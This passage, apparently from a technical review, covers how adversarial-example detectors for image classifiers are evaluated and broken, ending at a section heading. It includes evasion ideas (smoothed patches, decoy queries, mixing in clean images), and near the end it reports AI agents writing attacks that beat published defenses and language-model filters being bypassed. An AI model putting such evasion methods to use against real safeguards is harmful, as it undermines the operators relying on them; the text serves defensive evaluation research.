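Robust risk with detection does not count rejecting an altered image as an error, however slight the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this hides a serious fault. If a car's vision system rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign that it could have read, a person may have to take over.

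Their example is CCAT, a 2020 method that rejects inputs when the classifier's confidence is low. On MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.4, it rejects only 1.82% of clean images and has a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But changes of 0.02 or less can make it reject 99.3% of the test images, so an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working would almost always succeed.

Chen and colleagues therefore require correct answers for small changes and allow rejection only for larger ones. For a number α between 0 and 1, a system fails on an input if

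- some change of size up to αε leads to a wrong label or a rejection, or
- some change of size up to ε leads to a wrong label.

The failure rate is the robust risk with detection when α = 0 and the ordinary robust risk when α = 1. For two classes, they prove a more general form of the converse, using a detector that rejects inputs within δε of the classifier's decision boundary. This detector's failure rate is at most the classifier's robust risk at a radius equal to the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε.

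The best choice of δ makes both distances equal to (1 + α)ε/2. If α is 0, the classifier has to be robust only at ε/2, as in Tramèr's converse. If α is ½, meaning the system must answer correctly for changes up to half the budget, the classifier has to be robust at ¾ε. If α is 1, it has to be robust at the full ε, and being able to reject inputs no longer helps.

They also built a practical version, called CPR. It runs projected gradient descent from each input to search for a nearby point that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. On MNIST, they trained a classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3, gave CPR a search radius of 0.1 and tested the system at 0.4. It kept 90.4% robust accuracy with detection, whereas an adversarially trained classifier that rejected low-confidence inputs had 0%. These distances fit the halfway-point proof, except that 0.4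 is split into 0.3 and 0.1 instead of two equal halves.

The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller. CPR reached 57.1% at 8/255 and 21.9% at 16/255, compared with 50.0% and 15.1% for the best alternative. Requiring correct answers for changes up to a tenth of the budget did not lower either of CPR's results. CPR's designers ran these tests themselves, using several attacks aimed at both the classifier and the search. The result is at least plausible, because 57.1% at 8/255 implies a classifier that reaches only 57.1% at 4/255, where existing classifiers had already reached 79%.

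Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, also reject inputs near the boundary, but let the defender retrain the classifier on the unlabelled test images, including any that an attacker has altered. They report 73.9% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They checked this against 79%, which they call a theoretical upper bound, but that figure was only the best accuracy measured by then for a classifier at 4/255.

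It is hard to tell how much rejection alone contributes. In one comparison, adding rejection to an adversarially trained classifier raised its robust accuracy from 44.8% to 63.4%. In another experiment in the same paper, an attack designed for rejection reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier with rejection to 45.8%.

### Attacks outside the theorem

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, so the theorem covers only attacks whose size is a true distance. Tramèr gives adversarial patches as an exception. A patch attack can change the pixels in one small region by any amount, and its size is the number of pixels in that region. Suppose one patch alters the top left corner of an image and another then alters the bottom right. Each patch is small, but a single patch that covers both changes can be far larger than the two put together. A classifier that searched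 for an accepted image one patch away could therefore end up with an image that the detector was not designed to handle.

The theorem also assumes that an attack starts from a clean input and stays close to it. Gluch and colleagues instead study attackers who can submit any input but have limited computing power. They score a defense by how often it flags attacks compared with clean inputs, and they point out that Tramèr's proof does not apply in that setting.

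An early version of Gluch and Goldwasser's *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025) found that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification. The equivalence doesn't hold for generative tasks, where many answers can be correct. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a generative task in which a defender can answer correctly under attack but can't reliably detect the attack.

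## Which attacks detector papers test against, 2017 to 2026

Twelve of the 14 detectors that Tramèr checked had results that implied a better classifier than any then known. Most of those results came from fixed attacks, once the usual way to test a defense. By Tramèr and colleagues' rough count, almost none of the defenses examined in 2017 had faced an adaptive attack in their original papers, but the share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020.

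These counts come from different samples. The 2017 figure covers only the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined, while the later figures include defenses of every kind. The 2020 figure comes from the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, chosen from three conferences to illustrate a range of ideas. Testing may have changed less in papers published elsewhere.

Defenses continued to fail even as their designers did more adaptive testing. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the ten detectors with full knowledge of each, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defenses they examined, although the designers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr's group contacted every design team, and all but one replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

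Outside testing became easier over this period. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. By 2020, code for all 13 defenses was available publicly or on request.

Filters and other defenses for language models show a similar pattern. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* re-evaluated 12 of these defenses and got past most of them, although most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks.

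### How a test can fall short

Many tests use attacks that ignore the detector, which can still expose a bad one. Six of the ten detectors from 2017 did much worse than their designers believed when Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack on the classifier alone. Some designers had relied on the fast gradient sign method, which its inventors created to show that networks behave almost linearly, not to be a strong attack. Passing a test with a stronger attack of this kind is still only weak evidence that a detector works. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned existing attacks and their default settings against existing defenses, so these attacks may work poorly against a new one.

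Other designers borrow an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defense. Unless they change it to suit the new defense, it is still a fixed attack. Roth and colleagues, for example, borrowed averaging over noise, which did not address the excess confidence that their detector looks for. Tramèr and colleagues found such borrowing common. They suspect that earlier attack papers encouraged it by presenting only the final, successful attack, without explaining how the attackers found it or what they had tried that failed.

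An attack that targets the right detector can still be too weak, often because its loss is badly chosen. Sometimes the weakness is visible in the results, as it was for RADAR, where attacks succeeded less often as the budget grew.

### Nine papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers show all of these problems, though most now include some attack on the detector. The table below covers nine of them, three of which use unusual sources of evidence or study a different kind of attack:

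- *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how closely an image matches a set of text descriptions.
- Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, look for attacks in a sequence of queries.
- Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compare 11 defenses against adversarial patches.

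In the table, PGD stands for projected gradient descent and CW for Carlini-Wagner.

| Paper | Attacks | Does the attacker optimize against the detector? | Error measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues (2025) | Orthogonal descent; weighted sum | Yes, with three weights for the sum | Robust accuracy at 5% FPR | 33.7% under orthogonal descent, 20.7% under the best weighted sum |
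| Zheng and colleagues (2025) | 13 patch attacks; attacks on individual defenses | Only in the attacks on individual defenses | Average precision, attack success | Some defenses fail badly, others lose little |
| *GeoDetect* (2026) | Standard attacks; weighted sum; selective descent | Yes, with one weight for the sum | AUC | k-NN on Flickr30k falls from 0.96–1.00 to 0.51–0.68 |
| *USAD* (2026) | Five standard attacks; PGD against the statistic | Only in the last | Detection rate for batches at 5% FPR | Falls from 100% to 82% for batches of ten |
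| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) | Gradient sign, two iterative versions, DeepFool | Not in these four | TPR and FPR | 94.8% caught, 3.0% false alarms |
| Lee and colleagues (2026) | Five query attacks; noisy versions of two | Only in the noisy versions, and only against the first stage | TPR and FPR; attack success | 98–100% caught; no noisy attack succeeds |
| *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) | Five standard attacks; three attacks on the detector | Only in the last three | Mainly AUC | CIFAR-10 mean of 0.79 under attack |
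| *GraphRectify* (2026) | Gradient sign, PGD, a 100-step attack, CW-style | Yes, with equal weights | AUC; accuracy at one threshold | Mean AUC of 0.877, accuracy of 70.8% |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) | PGD, other L∞ attacks, an L2 attack | Yes | TPR at 5% FPR | 39% of PGD attacks caught on CIFAR-10 |

Eight of the nine papers include an attack on the detector, but nine papers are too few to estimate how common this is. In the table, only Yun and colleagues, *USAD* and Vashagh and Razavi-Far give results for an attack on the detector at a fixed false-positive rate. An AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is. If clean and adversarial scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.877 would catch about half of adversarial inputs at a 5% false-positive rate, and one with an AUC of 0.793 would catch about 31%.

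### Results before and after the detector becomes a target

The response-profile detector uses a model that places images and text in a shared space. It reduces an image's similarity to many text descriptions to 43 numbers, and a small network computes the detection score from them. Against attacks on the classifier alone, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to almost 1.00. When the attacks also targeted the detector, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.82 for projected gradient descent, 0.79 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.77 for an attack that warps the image. The detector still did better than the k-NN score, which averaged 0.69 in the same test.

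Another comparison in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* suggests that oblivious attacks are a poor way to rank detectors. The baseline used only the highest class probability, yet it beat the full detector on four of five attacks with one of three networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. This baseline would be unreliable against an informed attacker, who can easily adjust the classifier's confidence.

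*USAD* tests batches of images. It detected every batch of ten made with ordinary projected gradient descent, and 82% of batches when the attack also targeted its statistic. The detection rate of one of its two components, which measures how widely the images' internal features are spread, fell from 100% to 19%. With 30 or more images per batch, the complete test again detected every batch, but all the images in those batches were adversarial. When 80% of the images in a batch of 50 were clean, the test detected only 35% of batches, even though the attack did not target the statistic. An attacker who targeted the statistic and also mixed in clean images would probably evade detection more often.

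A detector that relies on a classifier's inner layers usually stops working when the classifier is replaced. *GraphRectify* addresses this with a detector that summarizes four layers as vectors, links the vectors in a small graph according to their similarity, and computes a score from the graph. For a new classifier, the detector keeps the part that processes the graph and learns only how to convert the new layers into suitable vectors. Across three datasets and three changes of classifier, this gave a mean AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for detectors trained from scratch.

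All four test attacks aimed to fool both the classifier and the detector. They fooled the classifier, which labelled only 9% of the attacked images correctly, but they seem to have been less good at evading the detector. The AUC rose from 0.836 under the one-step attack to 0.874 under 20 steps of projected gradient descent and 0.912 under the 100-step attack, although a longer search should make evasion easier. The fixed, equal weights on the two losses may explain this. Alternatively, the one-step attack may have fooled the classifier less often, and its failed images may have looked cleaner. In either case, the mean AUC is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

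Other papers from 2026 report strong results against standard attacks on the classifier. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and reports a near-perfect AUC on each. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.88 for the fast gradient sign method to 0.98 for projected gradient descent. These results don't show how well the methods would work if an attacker targeted the detector.

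Results also depend on which standard attack is used. The detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) did worse against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool than against most of the other attacks. CLIP reacts strongly to added noise, but those two attacks mostly change an image along its existing edges. An informed attacker could look for such changes.

### Detectors that watch a sequence of queries

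Some attackers can't see inside a model but can send it images and observe the answers. They can locate the decision boundary by repeatedly changing an image slightly and watching the output. This often takes tens of thousands of similar queries, so a detector can look for that pattern instead of checking each image separately. Researchers call this stateful detection.

An earlier stateful detector, Blacklight, divides each image into short runs of pixel values, converts them into compact codes, and flags an image that shares too many codes with earlier ones. It also flags harmless sequences of similar images, such as frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues try to avoid this with a detector that works in two stages:

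1. It rounds pixel values coarsely, using a secret random offset, and compares randomly chosen runs of them with earlier queries. Similar queries go into a group.
2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, it takes the probability that the classifier gives to one class on each query. It flags the group if successive probabilities are correlated.

Lee and colleagues expect the model's probabilities for camera frames to vary independently, even when the frames look alike. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift. Against five query attacks, their detector caught 98% to 100% of attack queries. Its average false-positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight at its default settings. It is unclear what the 6% measures, because the paper defines the false-positive rate both as the share of harmless queries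 that are flagged and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless.

For an adaptive test, Lee and colleagues used OARS, a method published in 2023 to defeat earlier stateful detectors. OARS first measures how much random noise makes similar queries look different to the detector, then runs an ordinary query attack with that much noise. Neither of two attacks modified this way succeeded within 50,000 queries, while the same attacks need roughly 20,000 to 35,000 without a defense. Lee and colleagues conclude that evading their detector would take so much noise that the attack would lose its purpose.

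However, the limit on visible change applies to the final adversarial image, not to the queries that lead to it. Noisy queries are an obstacle only if they make the search fail. They did in this test, but the test may have been too weak. The OARS attacks also failed every time on CIFAR-10 against Blacklight, a detector that Lee and colleagues evaded with a simpler attack of their own. That attack changed one pixel in each run so that the codes no longer matched.

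The researchers designed an attack specifically for Blacklight, but they tested their own detector with a borrowed method and attacked only its first stage. An attacker might target the second stage, for example by adding decoy queries that hide the drift in the probabilities. A query-sequence detector also can't help much against someone who prepares an image on another model and submits it once.

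### Defenses against patches

Patch attacks are easier to carry out physically than faint changes to a whole image, because an attacker can print a patch and wear it. They usually target object-detection models, which locate people or other objects in a picture. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 patch defenses on such models, using 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. They mainly measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how reliably a model finds people. Undefended models scored 31 on average against patches meant to hide people, and the three best defenses raised this to about 76.

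By the standard used for detectors, this was an oblivious test, because the attackers made the patches without regard to the defenses. Zheng and colleagues call these images a worst case because the attackers had full access to the object-detection models. The test showed that finding a patch and defending against it are different tasks. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, restored the most correct detections.

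In separate adaptive tests, attackers designed patches to defeat individual defenses. SAC, which finds and removes patches, failed easily. LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can evade it by making the patch smoother. Zmask, which looks for unusually strong activity inside the network, and Jedi, which looks for unusually complex pixel patterns, were harder to defeat. Suppressing either property also made the patches less effective, and a good detection statistic should have this effect on attacks that try to evade it.

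PAD also remained largely effective, but Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a large image-segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. The same difficulty protected many earlier defenses until attackers replaced the component that caused it with a smooth approximation. A patch that defeats PAD may therefore exist even though this attack didn't find one. PAD also takes about 32 seconds per image, which is too slow for most real-time uses.

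The benchmark includes two certified defenses, whose guarantees cover patches of limited size and number. Against one standard single-patch attack, the better of the two reached an average precision of 69 on one model, compared with 87 for NutNet. That comparison favours NutNet because a fixed attack doesn't test the worst case that the guarantees cover.

### The case for weaker attackers

Not everyone agrees that a detector has to withstand an attacker who knows the whole system, including the detector. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, argued that such an attacker is an extreme case. Their detector reduces the number of brightness levels in an image, blurs it if it is complex, and flags it if the classifier's label changes. The classifier stays the same, so its owner can take a public model and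 secretly add the detector. An attacker might then know every parameter of the classifier but not know that a detector exists.

The detector caught 95% of more than 21,000 attacks that ignored it. Attackers who knew about it succeeded 67.37% of the time, which Liang and colleagues present as making attacks harder. Stopping a third of attacks could be worthwhile if each attempt is expensive or leads to a ban, but it is worth much less if the attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed within three tries about 97% of the time.

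A threat model can reasonably limit an attacker's access. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test of a spam filter whose attackers can't see the model should differ from a test of a self-driving car's worst-case behaviour. But they call a non-adaptive evaluation "of very limited utility". An attacker with limited access can still design an attack for the kind of detector in use.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested how much keeping a detector's parameters secret protects it. They trained two copies of Metzen's detector on separate halves of the data and attacked one to fool the other. The attacker knew the classifier but not the second detector's parameters. On MNIST, 84% of low-confidence adversarial images transferred to the second detector. Raising the images' confidence increased the transfer rate to 98%. It also increased the average distortion by 28%, but the distortion was still too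 small for people to notice. Attacks on Grosse's detector and on dropout uncertainty also reached 98%.

Those experiments gave the attacker similar training data and knowledge of the defender's method, so a less prepared attacker would probably do worse. Secrecy also made the attack harder. Against Grosse's network, a transferred attack needed more than twice the distortion of a direct one, but nearly all of the increase came from hiding the classifier rather than adding the detector.

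*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine newer defenses against attackers without access to the parameters. Two of the nine include a detector, and one of these is the logit test from Roth and colleagues. The attacker labels part of the training data with the defended system's answers, trains a substitute model on that data, and uses the substitute to craft the attack. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network.

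Such tests can also expose failures that a test with full access misses. A defense may hide or distort its gradients, so that a direct attack fails while an attack through a substitute model succeeds, even though in theory more knowledge can only help an attacker. Mahmood and colleagues therefore recommend testing with both kinds of attacker.

Keeping a large commercial model secret does not reliably protect it either. Zhang and colleagues used public models to make images that also misled production systems whose weights and architecture they did not know.

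The claim that a detector makes attacks harder is more plausible, and some detectors did increase the distortion needed for evasion. But measuring how much extra distortion, computation or querying evasion takes requires an attacker who is trying to evade the detector, not an oblivious one.

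## Proposed standards for evaluating a detector

A detector's test results depend heavily on how hard its designers tried to evade it, so researchers who break defenses have proposed rules for testing them. Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study by recommending that researchers use the strongest known attacks, attack with full knowledge of the detector, report both true-positive and false-positive rates, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. They acknowledged that many of these recommendations might seem obvious, but most of the papers they had examined followed none of them. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues expanded the advice into a long checklist, and later papers added ways of testing the attacks themselves.

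### A claim that an experiment could refute

Under the 2019 checklist, designers should state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. A complete claim for a CIFAR-10 detector might be that an attacker who knows every parameter and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 succeeds on at most 20% of images, at a false-positive rate of 5%. An experiment could refute this claim. A general claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or, if the attacker has no limits, trivial to refute by replacing the picture.

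Anyone who tries to break the detector must also stay within its threat model. If its designers claim that it resists changes with an L2 distance of up to 1.5, an attack that changes every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 doesn't refute that claim, because its L2 distance is 5.5. Such an attack may still show that the detector has little practical use. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore attacked each detector under both the limit its designers had chosen and a standard one.

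A threat model can be precise but unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues ask designers concerned with security to describe a realistic attacker. They also object to limits on the attacker's effort, since hardly any real attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

### Attacks on the finished detector

Carlini and Wagner's rule about strong attacks excludes tests that rely only on the fast gradient sign method, which many weak defenses can stop. But no attack is the strongest against every defense, so a list of well-known attacks isn't enough. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing with an attack that the designers used in training, because the network may have adapted to that attack alone. They add that several attacks that work in nearly the same way count for little more than one. For instance, three of the four attacks in the test on medical scans were versions of the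 fast gradient sign method.

Testing a detector against an attacker who knows exactly how it works keeps designers from mistaking an attacker's ignorance for the detector's robustness. Such a test can still make a weak detector look strong, because the attack may fail if the loss it optimizes is badly chosen.

Whenever the designers change the detector, they also need to test the new version against a new attack aimed at it. Machine-learning researchers keep a separate test set for the same reason, because a model adjusted to score well on certain data may do worse on other data. After Hosseini and colleagues retrained their detector 25 times, it caught most of the original attacks but almost none of those aimed at the final version.

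A further rule concerns how to combine several attacks. Let s(x′) be 1 if the system labels x′ correctly or rejects it, and 0 otherwise. For n images x and a set of attacks a, the testers should report

(1/n) Σₓ minₐ s(a(x))

which counts the most successful attack on each image. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 50 of 100 images. Listed separately, they suggest that the system withstands half of all attacks. If they succeed on different images, though, an attacker who tries both will succeed on all 100. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the best single attack often comes close to the combined result. They still prefer the combined figure, partly because it prevents unhelpful conclusions such as "A resists one attack better and B resists another". With a randomized detector, some attempts will pass by luck, so the testers also have to state how many tries the attacker gets.

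A mathematical proof of robustness, where one is available, avoids the problem of weak attacks. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs for that reason, but point out that these proofs usually cover specific test images and don't guarantee robustness on new ones.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

Many of the items on the 2019 checklist compare one attack result with another:

| Change to the test | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
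|---|---|---|
| Raise the perturbation budget | Success rises or stays level | The search is faulty |
| Take many steps instead of one | Success rises | The step size or the gradient is wrong |
| Double the number of steps | Success hardly changes | The attack had not finished |
| Remove the budget | Success reaches 100% | The search is faulty |
| Deny the attacker gradients | Success falls | The defense hides its gradients |
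| Fix the defense's random choices | The attack succeeds | The attack fails for some other reason |
| Try 10,000 random changes per image | They reveal nothing new | The attack misses easy examples |

Some of these checks need care when the system can reject inputs. Carlini and colleagues expect a classifier's accuracy to fall to the level of guessing under a very large budget. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey. That argument doesn't carry over to a detector, which could reject the grey image. Attack success against a detector must still reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the image with a clean one from another class that the system accepts.

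The checks also apply only to attacks on the whole system, including the detector. An attack designed without regard to the detector may leave stronger traces as its budget grows, so a rising detection rate needn't mean anything is wrong. An attack that targets the detector can always use a smaller change than its budget allows, so its success rate should not drop as the budget grows.

Tramèr and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the two-criteria detector from Yu and colleagues. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, projected gradient descent succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and more than 32% with another. Results with the two losses usually differ by only a few percentage points. The gap led Tramèr and colleagues to read the code, where they found the raw gradients described earlier.

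Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Some useless defenses would probably pass every check, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not satisfy all of them. Comparing attacks can't reveal a mistake they all share. For example, if every attack minimizes the same inconsistent loss, the results may look orderly but greatly overstate how well the detector works.

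### Planting an adversarial example

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) automated part of this work. It defined six measurements that show when a gradient attack has gone wrong and a procedure for fixing each problem, and applied them to more than 15 models in three fields. Such indicators can detect only the kinds of failure that someone has already described.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, took a more direct approach. They altered a defense so that an adversarial example was certain to exist near each test image, and checked whether the attack could find one. For an ordinary classifier, the test works as follows:

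1. Take a clean image x and sample some points well inside the budget around it and others exactly at the edge, at distance ε.
2. Run all of these points through the network, and record the outputs of the layer before the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for x and the inner points and the other for the edge points. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
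4. Attack the resulting classifier, starting from x, with the method that the designers used on the original defense.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example for x, since it lies within the budget and gets a different label. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack. If the attack does little better than the random search, the attack is probably weak. If the random search succeeds very often, the test is too easy to be informative.

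Evaluating a detector requires two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted examples must also get past the detector, so the testers keep redrawing edge points until they find some that do. But the detector was designed for a different classification task and may rarely flag anything near x, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass this version. The inverted version reverses the detector's decision, so the attack has to find an altered image that the original detector would flag. An attack that takes the detector into account should be able to pass both versions.

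Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to published evaluations of 13 defenses, three of them detectors, and 11 evaluations failed. One of the 11 was for a detector from Yang and colleagues that nobody had independently re-tested. Its designers had used an attack that ignored the detector, and this attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues then wrote an attack that raised the classifier's loss while matching the features of a clean image. This attack scored 99% and reduced the system's robust accuracy to below 12%, from the reported 99%.

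The test also exposed a programming error in the evaluation of a classifier. The designers' attack found a planted example for only 4% of images, because some of the network's internal statistics kept changing while the attack ran. Holding these statistics constant and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised that share to 100%. The classifier's robust accuracy then fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test, so passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. In one, the attack tried to change the classifier's answer even when that answer was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test can't catch this flaw because the classifier starts with no mistakes on the test's two-class problem. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

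An attack can also fail the test and still break the defense, as four of the improved attacks did. One was the attack that Bryniarski and colleagues had used on the honeypot detector. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack may exist, but Bryniarski and colleagues had already reported a 100% success rate at a 5% false-positive rate. The planted examples may have been harder to find than those in the original system. Failing the test is therefore a reason to distrust a claim of robustness, but it doesn't invalidate a successful attack.

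The procedure also assumes that the classifier ends in a linear layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to some other designs, and they advise people who build unusual defenses to develop their own tests.

### What each measure leaves out

Even with a sound attack, accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector. On an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and raises no false alarms is 60% accurate. A detector that catches 90% of attacks but flags 70% of clean images is also 60% accurate, though almost nobody could use it. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

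Two detectors with the same AUC can also catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-positive rate. Suppose detector A gives half of attacks a higher score than any clean image, and can't distinguish the other half from clean images. Detector B gives half of clean images a lower score than any attack, and can't distinguish the other half from attacks. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a 1% false-positive rate, A catches 50.5% of attacks and B catches 2%.

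Bryniarski and colleagues report the attack success rate at a fixed false-positive rate, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier assigns the target label and the detector does not flag the image. A rate of 94% could mean that 94% of the images got the target label and none were flagged, or that all of them got it and the detector flagged 6%. Each target is a random wrong label, so the rate understates how often an attacker could succeed if any wrong label would do.

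The measures also divide by different totals. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 clean images and the classifier mislabels another 50. The testers attack the remaining 900. The attack changes the label of 800, and the detector flags 600 of those, so 200 attacks succeed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| True-positive rate, for images that fool the classifier | 600 of 800 | 75% |
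| Attack success at a 5% false-positive rate | 200 of 900 | 22% |
| Robust accuracy with detection | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |

Now suppose a more robust classifier is used and the attack changes only 100 labels, but the detector misses all 100. The true-positive rate drops to 0%, but robust accuracy rises to 80% because the classifier resists more of the attacks. A true-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attacks that fooled the classifier. Some papers also include failed attacks in the total, which changes the rate.

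Robust accuracy with detection is the best single figure for comparing whole systems, because it counts mistakes on clean images, false alarms and successful attacks. It doesn't separate these three kinds of failure, so readers also need the false-positive rate and the accuracy on clean images. As Chen and colleagues objected, it also counts every rejection of an altered image as a success, however harmless the alteration.

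### When attacks are rare

Laboratory tests often use equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, but in many real systems almost every input is clean. If π is the share of inputs that are adversarial, the chance that an alarm is real is

π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs:

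| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106. At the 5% false-positive rate that many papers use, the figure would be one in 527. Catching every attack at the original false-positive rate would improve it only to one in 101. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one clean input in 10,500. The CIFAR-10 test set, with only 10,000 images, is too small to show whether a detector achieves that rate.

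How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A website that asks a user to upload another photograph may tolerate a 1% false-positive rate, but a team that has to investigate 10,000 alarms to find 95 attacks probably can't. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are very unlikely and do little harm, any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable. The share of attacks can also rise, because an attacker who finds a way past the detector can use it repeatedly. The true-positive rate in the formula must therefore be measured on attacks designed to evade the detector.

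### Datasets and working code

Carlini and Wagner based their warning about MNIST on their finding that defenses whose designers had tested them only on MNIST tended to do badly on CIFAR-10. Some prevented the classifier from being accurate on CIFAR-10, some missed even the fast gradient sign method, and others were easier to evade. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test in 2017 but expected that researchers might later need harder datasets such as ImageNet. A second dataset helps only if it differs from the first in a way that affects the detector's performance. For example, two datasets of images with blank borders would both have made the detector based on late principal components look better than it was.

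Releasing code makes it much easier for outsiders to check a result. According to Carlini and colleagues, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses in their 2018 study as evaluating them. The 2019 checklist also includes releasing the trained model behind the published results and a single command that runs the whole defense on an input.

Published code often doesn't run. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 varied papers on defenses with public code, but could reproduce only 46. The code for most of the others still didn't work after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions. Outsiders can't easily check the results of these papers, though the researchers stress that this doesn't make the results wrong.

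### Can a machine build the attack?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them for each defense. As evidence, they cited AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that needs little tuning. It had been run on four of the 13 defenses they evaluated, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to detectors. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) reached a similar conclusion about defenses that adjust themselves to each input, since the most effective attack differed from one defense to the next.

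AI agents that write and run code offer another kind of automation, because they can examine a defense and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this on 51 implementations of real defenses and 24 simplified versions from a teaching course. The collection includes detectors as well as other types of defense. An agent succeeded if it reduced accuracy under attack to less than half of the accuracy on clean images. The table combines results from their March 2025 preprint with newer ones from the published version of *AutoAdvExBench*:

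| System | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Many of the failures in the preprint had more to do with software than with the defenses. The best agent got only 31 of the 51 real implementations running in the required form, and no agent broke any of the 16 that used an outdated version of one library. The attempts cost only roughly $0.50 to $4 per defense.

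The success rates have some limits as evidence. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defenses, and the agents may have seen those attacks in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its results much. Halving a system's accuracy is also easier than finding its true robustness. Carlini, Rando and colleagues caution that their versions of some defenses may not be the strongest ones.

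Results on language models support the same conclusion. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as a minimum standard for testing defenses. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated method matched or beat four earlier attacks against all but one of the defenses tested.

The claim from 2020 combined two ideas. The first is that no fixed attack works on every defense, and nothing in the newer results contradicts it. The second, that a person must design each attack, no longer holds in general, since agents had broken more than a third of the real implementations by 2025, and newer models would probably do better. It is therefore reasonable to expect a detector's designers to run an automated attack on it. If that attack fails, it needs the same checks as one written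 by a person.

### Which rules researchers follow and which they dispute

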